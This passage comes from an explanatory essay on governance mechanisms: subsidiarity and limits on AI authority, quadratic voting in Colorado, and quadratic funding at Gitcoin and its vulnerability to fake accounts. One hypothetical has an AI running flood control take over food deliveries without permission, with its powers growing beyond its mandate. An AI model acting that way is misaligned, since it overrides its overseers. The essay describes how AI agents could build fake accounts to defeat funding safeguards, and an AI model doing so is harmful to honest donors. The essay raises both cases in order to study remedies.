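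The threat of a yellow card may have led the Commission to drop some proposals before publishing them, and the figures would not include these. But the European Parliament found little evidence that national parliaments' objections led the Commission to change its proposals significantly. National parliaments also seem to be using the procedure less. In 2024 they sent the Commission 252 opinions, only 14 of which objected on grounds of subsidiarity, although numbers usually fall in a year when a new Commission takes office.

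National parliaments have asked for ten weeks instead of eight to object to a proposal, and for a yellow card to require a quarter of their votes instead of a third. The Commission opposes the lower threshold and says it would require a change to the treaties, as Agence Europe reported in *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. Both changes would produce more yellow cards, but the Commission would still judge objections to its own proposals. Valencia's irrigators avoided this problem by excluding the official whose canal was involved in a dispute from judging it.

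### Treating AI as a fourth centre of power

A more ambitious proposal would give some communities a veto. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems have become centres of power alongside people, the state and companies. They count a system as an actor when others have to organize their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They do not mean that these systems are conscious or should have legal rights.

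When the pandemic led Britain to cancel school exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to assign grades. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools because of those schools' past results. After a public outcry, the government went back to the teachers' assessments, returning the decision to the people closest to the students.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, recognized authority, and physical force. They then look at how each of the four actors can limit or pressure the others. The table gives some of their examples.

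| Power held by | Over people | Over the state | Over companies | Over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Voting, protest | Strikes, consumer choice, lawsuits | Refusing to use it |
| The state | Policing, surveillance | – | Regulation, taxes, antitrust law | Bans, nationalization, kill switches |
| Companies | Prices, product design | Lobbying, donations | – | Ownership, control of training data |
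| AI | Manipulating choices, eroding attention | Outpacing regulation, spreading misinformation | Automating decisions, manipulating prices | – |

The model for this is the American constitution, which was meant to let each branch of government stop abuses by the others. The bottom row of the table does not fit that model. An AI system that spreads misinformation is not restraining an abusive state, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to preserve this power for the sake of balance. In the top row, strikes and consumer choice lose their force once companies no longer need workers and customers, so people would have to rely more on votes and lawsuits.

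The specific checks that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest are more persuasive than the general scheme. Communities could veto an AI system after an assessment of its effects, much as some can block a building project. Humans could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and any authority given to AI would expire unless renewed. Open-source, public and private developers would compete so that no one developer controlled the technology.

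Other checks would operate centrally. Organizations that use AI would owe a legal duty to the people it affects, as company directors do to shareholders. Independent bodies could demand evidence and impose penalties. The law would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Public AI infrastructure would keep states and citizens from depending entirely on companies.

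The local veto is much stronger than a yellow card, because the company would have to persuade the community rather than the other way round. But a town that rejects AI in its offices may have higher costs than its neighbours and lose businesses to them, until it feels forced to accept AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that spreading power too widely can start a race to the bottom, and they warn that committees could multiply while decisions stall. They therefore want authority to move temporarily to the centre when AI advances fast enough to create risks for the whole system. But if AI keeps advancing quickly, it is unclear when, if ever, that authority would return to the local level.

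### When the higher authority is always more capable

Rost, who directs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, raises the most serious objection to subsidiarity. Rost's example is an AI far more capable than any human institution and given a single job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI tries to do its job properly. The usual reason for moving a decision to a higher level is that lower levels have shown they can't handle it. If the AI is better than human institutions at almost everything, that reason applies to almost every decision, and the AI's powers will keep growing.

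Rost describes three ways this could happen. Suppose a country puts an AI in charge of flood control. It prevents two bad floods, so parliament lets it run the reservoirs and later set the price of water. Each step is democratic and looks sensible. Then a drought threatens the food supply, and the AI takes over food deliveries without permission. This works, so parliament approves it afterwards. The boundaries of the original job are also vague. New houses and roads affect how quickly rain runs off the land, which gives the AI a reason to rule on building permits too. After twenty years, the country's elected councils might have little left to decide, even though parliament approved nearly every change.

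The wording of Article 5(3) offers some protection because it requires the lower level to fall short before a task is moved away from it. This is safer than giving each task to whoever does it best, since a council that runs a decent library is not failing just because an AI would run a better one. But what counts as good enough depends on what people have come to expect. If AI-run hospitals missed one tumour in a thousand, a hospital that missed one in fifty would no longer seem adequate, even if it had been among the best in the country ten years earlier.

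A better reply appeals to self-government. An AI might well divide Valencia's water more efficiently than the farmers do. The farmers could accept this and still keep their turns and their court, because they value running their own affairs. Rost agrees that the AI's greater efficiency does not refute this reply.

Subsidiarity has limits. Some local decisions harm outsiders. A mediocre council library mostly affects the council's own residents, but a council that runs its own flood defences might flood the town downstream. Local majorities can also mistreat minorities, and James Madison, a principal drafter of the American constitution, argued that they do so more easily in small communities. Finally, voters who hand another task to an AI are also governing themselves, so respect for their wishes can't be a reason to stop them. Any limit on the AI's powers would therefore have to bind the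 voters too, at least for a time, as constitutions do.

A fixed limit would therefore start with a list of decisions that stay with people however well an AI performs. Follesdal mentions lists of powers as an alternative to subsidiarity, and the proposed ban on AI in criminal sentencing and asylum cases would belong on such a list. For all other decisions, Rost suggests a different remedy for each way an AI's powers could grow.

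Constitutional rules could make it hard to give an AI new tasks, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote and ending each grant of power after five years. Emergency powers would need limits agreed in advance. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the crisis. However, he lived among people who could have punished him for staying on. An independent body would also have to settle disputes about where the AI's job ends. Unlike the Commission's answer to a yellow card, its rulings would have to be binding, and its members would need advice from someone other than the AI whose powers were in dispute.

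Rost thinks better institutional design might solve this problem, but doesn't say the same of some other problems a superior AI would create. The limits on the AI would have to hold even though it could always show people what they would gain by relaxing them, and might be able to resist if they refused. People would also need to remain able to do the work themselves. The British government could scrap its grading algorithm within days because teachers still knew how to assess their students. A town that had left its water supply to an AI for twenty years might win the right in court to take it back, then find that nobody knew how to run the pumps. To remain able to take over, the town would have to keep paying some people to do the work, even if the AI did it more cheaply.

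## Voting rules that reward honest reporting

Most groups give each member one vote, so a resident who barely cares about a decision has as much say as a neighbour whose life it will change. To take strength of feeling into account, a group has to ask people how much they care, and people who know their answers will sway the decision have a reason to exaggerate.

Mechanism design is the theory of choosing rules so that self-interested people with private information produce a desired outcome. Leonid Hurwicz began it in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed it further. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages and a pre-set rule turns those messages into an outcome. Auctions and elections both fit this definition.

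### Three neighbours and a park

Suppose three neighbours could build a park for 150 and split the cost equally. The park is worth 130 to the first, 40 to the second and 10 to the third. Each would pay 50, so the first would be 80 better off, the second 10 worse off and the third 40 worse off. A majority would vote against the park, although the three together would gain 30.

They could solve this by sharing the cost unequally. If they paid 110, 32 and 8, all three would gain. But only the neighbours know what the park is worth to them, and they have a reason to understate it if their bills depend on what they say. Suppose they make sealed offers and build the park if the offers reach 150. Each hopes the others will pay. If they all offer half of what the park is worth to them, the offers total 90 and they don't build the park.

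Hurwicz introduced the idea of incentive compatibility for rules that avoid this problem by making it in each person's interest to report their true preferences. The revelation principle, which several economists worked out in the 1970s, shows that a designer never needs to consider any other kind of rule.

Suppose that halving is each neighbour's best strategy. A mediator could ask for their true values and do the halving for them. Lying would only move a neighbour's offer away from half, which was already the best offer, so each neighbour does best by being honest, and the outcome stays the same. This works for any mechanism. If no rule that rewards honesty achieves a goal, then no rule does, and economists have used this to show that some goals are impossible, such as a voluntary bargaining procedure that never misses a worthwhile deal.

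### A tax on changing the result

In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a rule that would give the neighbours a reason to report honestly. Under their pivot mechanism, the neighbours report how much they would gain or lose from the park, and they build it if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the result pays a tax equal to the net loss that change causes the others, based on their reports.

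If everyone is honest, the total is 80 − 10 − 40 = 30 and the park goes ahead. Without the first neighbour the total would have been −50, so the first neighbour changed the result and pays a tax of 50, which leaves a gain of 30. The other two did not change the result, so they pay no tax.

The third neighbour might try to stop the park by claiming a loss of 80, which would lower the total to −10 and defeat the plan. But the other two reports add up to +70, so the third neighbour would have changed the result and would have to pay a tax of 70 to avoid a loss of 40. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that honesty is always at least as good for the person reporting as any lie. A person's own report determines whether they change the result, but the tax for changing it depends only on what the others report. Changing the result is worthwhile only if it matters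 more to the person than the tax, and an honest report changes it in exactly those cases.

The proof covers only people acting alone. If the second and third neighbours both claim to lose 200, the total is −320 and they block the park. Removing either report still leaves a total of −120, so neither neighbour changed the result and neither pays anything. Neither would gain by backing out of the pact alone. Maskin worked on this kind of problem, where a mechanism has a good equilibrium (a set of reports that nobody gains by changing alone) but also bad ones that the designer wants to eliminate.

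Refunding the tax to the other neighbours can reward lying. Suppose the second and third neighbours split the first one's 50. If the third claimed a loss of 60 instead of 40, the park would still go ahead, but the first neighbour's tax would rise to 70 and the third's share of it from 25 to 35. Osborne and Rubinstein report that no refund scheme avoids this problem. If a rule keeps honesty optimal and approves exactly those projects with a positive total, its payments cannot always sum to zero, so some money has to leave the group.

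People may also resent paying a tax when nothing gets built, and it takes some thought to see why honesty is best. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* found that letting people choose how much to contribute produced better results than the pivotal mechanism in a laboratory experiment where participants knew each other's payoffs.

A rule without a tax would be more appealing, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem severely limits what such rules can do. Suppose the neighbours rank a park, a playground and a car park. If any of the three could win and no single person dictates the result, somebody will sometimes do better by ranking them falsely. For instance, a supporter of the park might put the playground first to stop the car park. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options, where nobody gains by voting for the side they oppose, but such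 a vote doesn't measure how much anyone cares. It doesn't apply to the pivot mechanism either, because that mechanism uses payments and assumes that the park's value to people does not depend on how much money they have left.

### Paying for votes by the square

Quadratic voting is simpler and harder for two people to break, but it gives up the guarantee that honesty is best. Voters buy votes for or against a proposal, and *v* votes cost *v*² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second another 3 and the third another 5. *Quadratic voting and the public good* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) traces the idea to economists who worked on shared goods in the 1970s, though Glen Weyl turned it into a rule for yes-or-no decisions.

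If winning is worth *u* credits to a voter who thinks one more vote has a chance *p* of changing the result, that vote is worth *pu* credits. Since *v* votes cost *v*² credits, an extra vote costs about 2*v*. It makes sense to keep buying until 2*v* = *pu*, or *v* = *pu*/2. If everyone has the same *p*, people who care twice as much buy twice as many votes, and the side with the larger total value wins.

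Three neighbours are too few for this theory, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The table assumes that *p* is 0.1 and compares the quadratic price with a steeper one, *v*³.

| Neighbour | Value of the park | Votes when *v* votes cost *v*² | Votes when *v* votes cost *v*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +80 | 4 for | 1.63 for |
| Second | −10 | 0.5 against | 0.58 against |
| Third | −40 | 2 against | 1.15 against |
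| Total | +30 | 1.5 for | 0.10 against |

The steeper price discourages the first neighbour too much, so the park loses. A flatter price gives too much weight to strong preferences. If *v* votes cost *v* to the power of 1.5, votes rise with the square of intensity, and one person who would gain 50 outvotes two who would each lose 30. Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price always gets the right answer. The rule approaches dictatorship by whoever cares most as the price gets flatter, and one person, one vote as it gets steeper.

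The proof holds only if all voters agree on *p* and there are many yes-or-no decisions, each minor enough that saved credits keep a steady value. Society must also regard the distribution of credits as fair, because the proof defines the best outcome as the one worth the most credits in total.

Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that voters will not agree on *p* exactly. Their earlier paper, *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), drops that assumption and analyses voters whose values are drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows. When one side is stronger on average, most people buy very few votes, so a rare extremist on the other side can find it worthwhile to buy enough to overturn the result alone. The chance that such a person exists shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, and the expected loss disappears as the electorate grows. This is reassuring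 for a large electorate of strangers, but less so for one in which everyone follows the same news and values move together.

### Colorado's experiment

Every year Colorado's legislature sets aside money for new bills. In 2019 it had $40 million for more than 100 bills that would have cost over $120 million in total. A straight vote among the 41 Democrats in the House would not have helped much, Adam Rogers explained in Wired, because each of them had probably sponsored at least one of the bills. The year before, they had each picked 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals.

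Hansen heard about quadratic voting from a friend, who put him in touch with Weyl, and the House Democrats tried it. As The Colorado Sun (2019) reported, they voted anonymously on a computer that did most of the arithmetic. A bill on equal pay for women came first, and five of the top ten concerned health care. Members gave some extra votes to their own bills but did not spend everything on them. According to Colorado Politics (2021), each Democratic legislator had 100 credits by 2021, enough for ten votes on one bill or five votes on each of four bills.

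Hansen was pleased with the clearer ranking, but said that many of the bills would undoubtedly have received money under any procedure. The Senate Democrats ranked their favourites, and their budget chair thought this was more straightforward and produced a similar outcome. Nobody can tell which method chose better, because the two chambers differed in other ways. The trial showed that busy politicians can use quadratic voting, and that it can separate bills to which a simpler ballot gave similar scores.

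It also showed what happens when *p* varies. A plan to legalize sports betting, one of the session's most important proposals, received few votes. According to Hansen, members knew party leaders would fund it anyway and saved their credits for bills in doubt. The totals therefore partly measured how uncertain a bill's prospects were, so the ranking was not a reliable list of what Democrats cared about.

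Democrats in both chambers used quadratic voting in later years, and Senate Republicans joined them in 2022, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. RadicalxChange, a foundation Weyl helped launch, ran the polls and destroyed the individual ballots. In the Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024), Judge David Goldberg found that this broke Colorado's open meetings law. Although legislators had voted separately, he held that sending their votes through an outside firm amounted to a closed meeting. He called quadratic voting itself lawful and useful, provided the public could see how each member voted. That April, Democrats replaced it with a different process for choosing which bills to fund from about $22 million, Colorado Politics (2024) reported.

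Hansen valued anonymity because it let members vote without pressure from colleagues, which is also why citizens vote in secret. But legislators act for their voters, who cannot dismiss them for choices they never learn about. Publishing the ballots would solve this principal-agent problem. It would also make deals between legislators easier to enforce, since each could check that the other had voted as agreed.

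### What survey experiments found

The Colorado case provides no way to measure whether the right bills won. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tried to provide such a measure using 647 Californians and four proposals that campaigners were preparing for the state's 2016 ballot. Participants divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each mattered to them. About half then voted under a simplified quadratic rule, which let them cast either four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5, or one of weight 2.

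All four results were the same as under majority voting. Because one sample is weak evidence, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from it and modelled several ways people might use their votes. On average, a minority won at least one proposal in 30% of these electorates. On a scale where coin tosses score 0% and the best possible results score 100%, quadratic voting scored 98% and majority voting 94%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 31% of the electorates where a minority won at least one proposal, people were worse off overall than under majority rule.

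Many participants had concentrated their votes too much. About 40% chose the single heavy vote, although only 24% should have done so given the points they had assigned. A simpler rule, which gives everyone an ordinary vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to use anywhere, did almost as well when Casella and Sanchez pooled their data. It scored 94%, against 97% for quadratic voting and 89% for majority voting. On these four proposals, most of the improvement came from letting people show how strongly they felt, rather than from the exact quadratic formula.

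Quadratic voting has a stronger record as a way to measure opinion. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans about ten policies. One group rated how strongly they felt, a second also rated how important each issue was to them, and a third spent 100 credits under the quadratic rule. All respondents could then act on their views, for example by donating to a gun control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. Ordinary ratings predicted these actions reasonably well, but quadratic votes improved on them most consistently. Quadratic votes also separated people who would have given the same answer on an ordinary scale, where some may only repeat their party's line.

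### Money, pacts and motives

In the original version of quadratic voting, people bought votes with money, which raises the objection that the rich would win. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this problem in the pivot mechanism with two rich people who would each pay 100 for a project that seriously harms 99 poor people, who can each afford only 1 to stop it. The project goes ahead because the total is a net 101 in favor, and neither rich person pays a tax because neither changes the result alone. Quadratic voting with money would give the same result, since votes follow willingness to pay.

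Giving everyone the same number of credits largely answers this objection, because a billionaire would get no more than a cleaner. Equal credits would also give people influence even if they earned nothing, which would matter a great deal if AI took over most paid work. But equal credits show only what each person cares about most. Someone whose home, job and health all depend on the ballot gets the same 100 credits as someone who is mildly curious about it. Cavaillé and colleagues similarly note that two people who each spend 9 credits on a proposal may not care about it equally. Wealthy people could also regain extra influence if others sold them their votes.

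Pacts between voters are harder to deal with. Suppose Ana cares only about issue A and Ben only about issue B. If each spends 100 credits on their own issue, each issue gets 10 votes. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both issues, each person gets about 7.1 votes per issue, and each issue gets about 14.1 in total. Ten people with ten different causes could raise each cause from 10 votes to about 31.6 by splitting their credits evenly. The advantage grows with the square root of the group's size, which also makes fake accounts attractive.

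Two people with a pact therefore gain something under quadratic voting, but they cannot impose their will without giving anything up, as the two neighbours could. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Weyl has shown that the rule withstands some forms of collusion and fraud fairly well. Secret ballots also make pacts harder to enforce, because Ana can promise Ben 50 credits and then spend all 100 on her own issue. However, according to a reference page also titled *Quadratic Voting*, the election law scholar Richard Hasen expects collusion and unequal wealth to defeat the rule in practice.

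Another objection is that the derivation assumes people weigh the cost of each vote against its chance of changing the result. In a national election that chance is so small that a purely self-interested voter would hardly bother to vote. People vote out of duty, loyalty or anger, or because they want to help others. The rule may still work if these motives grow in proportion to how much an issue matters to people, and Lalley and Weyl point to laboratory experiments in which votes were roughly proportional to values. But nothing guarantees that this proportionality holds outside the laboratory. Voting to help others can also distort the result, because when someone supports the park for a neighbour's sake, the neighbour's enjoyment counts twice.

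A limited budget discourages empty gestures, because credits that people spend to please their party can't go toward what they want themselves. This is a good reason to prefer quadratic votes to opinion polls, but a weaker reason to let them decide elections. Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against using quadratic voting in high-stakes politics without first testing it further on a smaller scale.

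### Fixed preferences and the choice of questions

The theory takes each person's *u* as given, but people often work out what they want by listening to others. When working groups in Colorado's executive branch used quadratic voting to set their priorities in 2020, members first argued for and against the proposals, so the ballots recorded opinions that the discussion had helped form.

Less honest persuasion can shape opinions too, and quadratic voting rewards one kind of it more than majority rule does. A campaign gains nothing under majority rule by making people who already plan to vote for it angrier, but under quadratic voting those people would buy more votes. An AI system that could easily stir up strong feelings would therefore be especially useful to a campaign under quadratic voting, although AI that changes preferences is a problem for other institutions as well.

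The theory also takes the list of proposals as given, without specifying who writes it. Minority voters with 100 credits each can cast 10 votes apiece against one threatening proposal. If the majority introduces ten such proposals at once, each voter in the minority can cast only about 3.2 votes per proposal. Posner and Weyl argued in *Voting Squared* (2015) that quadratic voting protects minorities better than devices such as supermajorities and rights that judges enforce. That may be true if the ballot is fair, but a right that no vote can remove is safer when the minority's opponents choose the proposals.

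In Colorado, legislators used quadratic voting to rank bills competing for $40 million of a state budget of about $30.5 billion. A committee had already settled most of the rest, and party leaders could still fund bills that ranked low. A community that wanted quadratic voting to give people real influence would have to decide who may add a proposal, how soon a defeated one may return, and whether the result is binding. Quadratic funding loosens control of the agenda by letting anyone propose a project and using people's donations to determine how much public money it receives.

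## Quadratic funding and the problem of fake accounts

Governments and employers often match donations. In 2018, for example, New York City paid candidates for city office six dollars for every dollar of a small donation. Such ratios are mostly arbitrary. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed replacing them with a formula now usually called quadratic funding.

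Quadratic funding determines how much a project receives by adding up the square roots of the donations to it and squaring the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the root is 10 and the project receives $100. In the first case, a sponsor such as a government or a foundation pays the $9,900 that the donors don't. The sponsor doesn't need to know which projects are worthwhile, and in principle anyone can propose one.

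### Why the formula works

Suppose 100 people use a free computer program, and each would gain 5 cents from an extra dollar of maintenance. Together they would gain $5, so the dollar is worth spending. But a user who gives a dollar gets only 5 cents back, so nobody gives. Economists call such a program a public good because people can use it without paying, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others.

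Quadratic funding gives each user a reason to contribute. Once all 100 have given $1, one more cent from any user raises the project's funding by about $1, which is worth 5 cents to that user. Users therefore keep giving until an extra dollar of maintenance is worth only one cent to each of them, or $1 to all 100 together. Any maintenance beyond that point would cost more than it is worth.

This also works when donors differ. If *S* is the sum of the square roots of all the donations, an extra dollar from someone who has given *c* adds *S*/√*c* to the project's funding. That person stops giving when an extra dollar of funding is worth √*c*/*S* to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly $1 to the group.

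The proof assumes that donors care only about their own benefit, that this benefit grows more slowly as funding rises, and that donors ignore any tax they pay towards the match. It also assumes that each donor is a single verified person. As with quadratic voting, using money favours the rich unless everyone gets the same amount to donate.

No sponsor can match donations without limit. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, calculates each project's full match and then reduces all the matches by the same proportion to fit the pool, as Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) explain in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. Suppose a second project gets $10 from each of ten people, which earns it a full match of $900. The two projects' full matches total $10,800, so if the pool holds only $1,080, each match is cut to a tenth and the projects get $990 and $90.

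With matches cut to a tenth, donors stop giving when an extra dollar of funding is still worth about $10 to them as a group. That leaves projects underfunded, but less so than with no match, when 100 identical users would stop giving at the point where an extra dollar was worth $100. Buterin and colleagues also show that all widely supported projects fall short by roughly the same proportion, so none has an unfair advantage. But because the pool is fixed, any money one project gains comes from the others.

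### Gitcoin's rise and retreat

Gitcoin held its first round in early 2019, with a few hundred donors, according to a history on Gitcoin's forum that the AI model Claude compiled from older posts. A round in December 2021 raised $6.1 million for about 1,800 projects. In the previous round, one project had taken about 65% of the money in its category, so Gitcoin capped each project's share of the matching funds at 2.5%. In August 2024, 7,700 donors supported 517 projects in rounds that communities ran themselves.

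The October 2025 programme was worth about $1.8 million, but only $300,000 of this was matching money for its two standard quadratic rounds. About 1,286 people gave $36,657 in those rounds, so the pool added roughly $8 to each dollar. The money went to 78 projects, mainly tools for programmers on the Ethereum blockchain and software that connects blockchains. The previous programme had three times as many projects and received $95,278 in donations. Gitcoin concluded that quadratic funding alone does not reach less visible infrastructure, and it now also uses methods such as prediction markets and rewards for past work.

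Gitcoin had shrunk by then. In 2025 it closed Grants Lab, its main business unit (The Defiant, *Gitcoin to Shut Down Grants Lab*, 2025). By the end of that year it had $17 million left and two full-time staff (Gitcoin, 2025). Its founder, Kevin Owocki, credits quadratic funding with "$70m in outcomes" between 2018 and 2021, but told members during the 2026 budget debate that Gitcoin should consider winding down if it could not pay for new ideas. In its *2026 strategy*, Gitcoin planned a 25th round that would focus on a single field and combine grants with investments.

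In April 2026 MathildaDV.eth (2026), one of Gitcoin's organizers, announced that its treasury would move to an account that needs four of five signatures. She feared that an attacker could win a single vote and take the money. Members still vote on what they want done, but the signatories carry it out. Other groups continue to use quadratic funding. For instance, the security company CertiK gave $50,000 to a round for Ethereum security on the donation platform Giveth, according to MPost's *CertiK Supports Ethereum Security Fund With $50K Contribution*.

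### One donor with 100 accounts

The person who gave $100 and attracted no match could instead open 100 accounts and give $1 from each. The project would then receive $10,000, and if the donor owned the project, $9,900 of that would be profit. If the match came from the fixed pool of $1,080, the fraudster would take about $516. The match for the honest project with 100 donors would fall from $990 to about $516, and the match for the one with ten donors would fall from $90 to about $47.

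Buterin and colleagues warned that without control over fraud, quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground". In Gitcoin's June 2022 round, analysts classed about 16,000 of 44,000 contributors as fake, along with 168,000 of 623,000 donations. They blocked $879,000, about a quarter of the money at stake. Outsiders could not check these figures because the analysts kept their methods secret. The figures also exclude any fakes the analysts missed.

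Charging for each account reduces the profit from fraud but does not remove the incentive. If an account costs $1, a fraudster with $200 does best by opening 100 accounts and giving $1 from each, which brings in $10,000 before the match is scaled down. If an account costs $4, the fraudster does best by opening 25 and giving $4 from each, which brings in $2,500. But at that price, spending $400 brings in $10,000 again.

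*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that a voting rule based on the square root of each account's money gives a fraudster votes in proportion to money if people can open as many accounts as they like at a fixed price. In quadratic funding, the total of the square roots is then squared, so a fraudster who doubles the money quadruples the return. A charge that rose with each new account could stop this, but only if someone knew which accounts belonged to the same person.

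Bennett and colleagues also replayed 50 votes from five blockchain organizations. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would need $302.6 million on average to match all the honest voters if each token carried one vote. Under a square-root rule, an attacker with many accounts would need about $75,000. In a real vote, other members might notice the attack and turn out to vote against it, but closing that gap would take an enormous number of them.

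### Friends, fans and cartels

Real people can exploit the formula too. If ten developers have $100 each to donate and each gives it all to their own project, nobody gets a match. If they agree instead to give $10 each to all ten projects, every project has ten donors and earns $1,000 before scaling. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes the same kind of pact in a programme that admits only approved voters, so checking identities does not prevent it.

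Buterin and colleagues hoped that cartels would fall apart. In their example, the matching pool covers only a tenth of the full matches, and 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project, then share the $1 million it receives. Each makes a profit of $9,000. But a member who secretly contributes nothing still gets a share of $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from paying. If the pool covered more than about half of the full matches, members would make more by paying, and the cartel would hold together.

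Many donors who act together have no intention of cheating. Miller and colleagues prove that if people also donate for the sake of others who benefit, quadratic funding gives a project too much money. For example, a project that helps one person with many generous friends can take money from one that helps two people without such friends. Six of the eight volunteer organizers they interviewed thought that Gitcoin's rounds had rewarded popularity too much, and several called them a "popularity contest". One countered that a loud project with no results would lose its support after a round or two.

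Quadratic funding is meant to help communities pay for what they share, but the proof behind it holds only if their members do not coordinate or care about each other. A sponsor cannot simply punish coordination, because that would also punish neighbours who meet, agree that they need a playground and all donate to it.

### Checking identities and comparing donors

Gitcoin's main identity check is a service called Passport. Users earn "stamps" by showing, for instance, that they control established social media accounts. To qualify for a match in October 2025, donors needed either a stamp score above 15 or a score above 50 from a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a real person. Donations of a dollar or less were not matched.

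Proof of personhood is a stricter check that aims to give each person exactly one credential. Worldcoin does this by scanning people's irises, while BrightID relies on who knows whom. A fraudster then has to buy credentials from real people or forge them. Bennett and colleagues think such systems are necessary but not sufficient, because they work only while credentials cost more than an attacker could gain with them.

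Gitcoin also reduces the match when a project's donors behave alike. Miller and colleagues designed this discount, which sorts donors into groups and gives a project a larger match when its donors come from different groups. Since Gitcoin knew little about its donors, it used their donations to define the groups. Each project's donors form a group, and a donor's weight in it is the share of their total donations that went to that project.

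To calculate a project's match, the formula takes every pair of groups and leaves out anyone who belongs to both. For each pair, it adds up what the remaining members of each group gave the project, multiplied by their weights. It then takes the square root of the product of the two sums, so a pair adds nothing to the match unless people on both sides gave. The table applies this formula to a project that receives $1 from each of 100 accounts, before any scaling to fit the pool.

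| What else each account gives | Match without the discount | Match with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9,900 | $0 |
| $1 to the same second project | $9,900 | $0 |
| $1 to one of 50 other projects, two accounts per project | $9,900 | $2,450 |
| $1 to a different project for every account | $9,900 | $4,950 |

The discount wipes out the simplest fraud, but it equally penalizes 100 real people who give only to the project they love. One organizer complained that it also penalizes people who independently agree on which projects are good. Four of the eight people interviewed worried that it gave people less reason to take part, although all eight thought it distributed money better than the original formula.

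Organizers could choose between the two, and 32 of 38 rounds used the discount or a blend. Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors who cared about each other to varying degrees, and the discount produced better results than plain quadratic funding throughout. But the simulation had one project and unlimited matching money, so it did not test competition for a fixed pool or attempts to manipulate the formula.

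The discount seems to have worked against fake accounts in 2025. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* reports that the organizers searched for fakes that had passed the identity check and found that excluding them made no practical difference once the discount was applied. This result covers only the fakes they could recognize.

### What AI agents do to these defences

Stamps work because building a hundred convincing online lives is tedious. A capable AI agent could keep 100 social media accounts active for a year, each with different interests and friends, and make plausible payments from each. If this lowered the cost of a convincing account from $4 to $1, a fraudster with $200 could collect four times as much. Raising the required score would help only briefly, since agents can collect more stamps.

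The discount is harder to beat, because a fraudster has to give real money to other projects. But the last two rows of the table show how an agent could do it, by reading the list of projects and giving each fake account its own favourites. With one separate favourite per account, the fraudster recovers half of the original match. With two per account, at $1 each, the match rises to $13,200 before scaling, which is more than the fraudster would have got without the discount. A large round with many small projects would be the easiest to exploit.

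AI could also make honest donors look fake. Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025) describes a system tried that year in which people donate to a bundle of 5 to 50 projects and an AI agent divides the money among them. If thousands of people let the same agent choose for them, their donations might be almost identical, and a discount based on individual donations would treat them as little more than one donor. This is arguably fair, because all those donations reflect a single judgment. But these people would lose influence by delegating, probably without knowing it.

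An iris scan should be a better defence against fake accounts, because software has no iris to scan. But it only proves that a person enrolled, not that the person makes the decisions. People could enrol and then rent out their credentials, and one agent could operate thousands of them at once. The defence then depends on the lowest price people will accept for their credentials. If AI pushed down wages, more people might need the money.

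Agents would also make cartels more stable. Members are tempted to cheat when nobody can see who has donated, but donations on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so an agent could check each one and pay only the members who kept their promise. Gitcoin's October 2025 privacy round encrypted people's choices, which makes it harder for a briber to confirm that they voted as agreed. Secrecy doesn't help against fake accounts, because their owner already knows how they voted, and it offers little protection when someone hands over control of a credential.

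Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a proposal to pass two separate votes, one under a square-root rule and one in which votes are proportional to money. Fake accounts could swing only the first vote. This would protect a treasury, but it would also give the rich a veto, which the square-root rule was supposed to prevent. An alternative with a smaller drawback is to also require support from a minimum number of verified people, although rented credentials would count towards that number.

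### Who pays for proof of identity

Stronger checks burden honest people. Someone who links social media accounts to a blockchain account may reveal which causes they support to anyone who connects the two, so a dissident or an employee might prefer not to donate. Someone whose iris scan leaks cannot change their iris as they would a password. Bennett and colleagues note that personhood systems also exclude people who are unable or unwilling to enrol. A pensioner without social media might fail a stamp test that an AI agent would pass, so a higher threshold could keep out more of the people it is meant to protect.

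Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over everyone who needs them. A company that withdraws a donor's credential can shut that donor out of every programme that relies on it. To protect their agency, people would need a way to appeal to someone outside the company, and preferably a choice of issuers. But with several issuers, one person can get a credential from each unless the issuers compare records, which creates the central database that privacy advocates fear.

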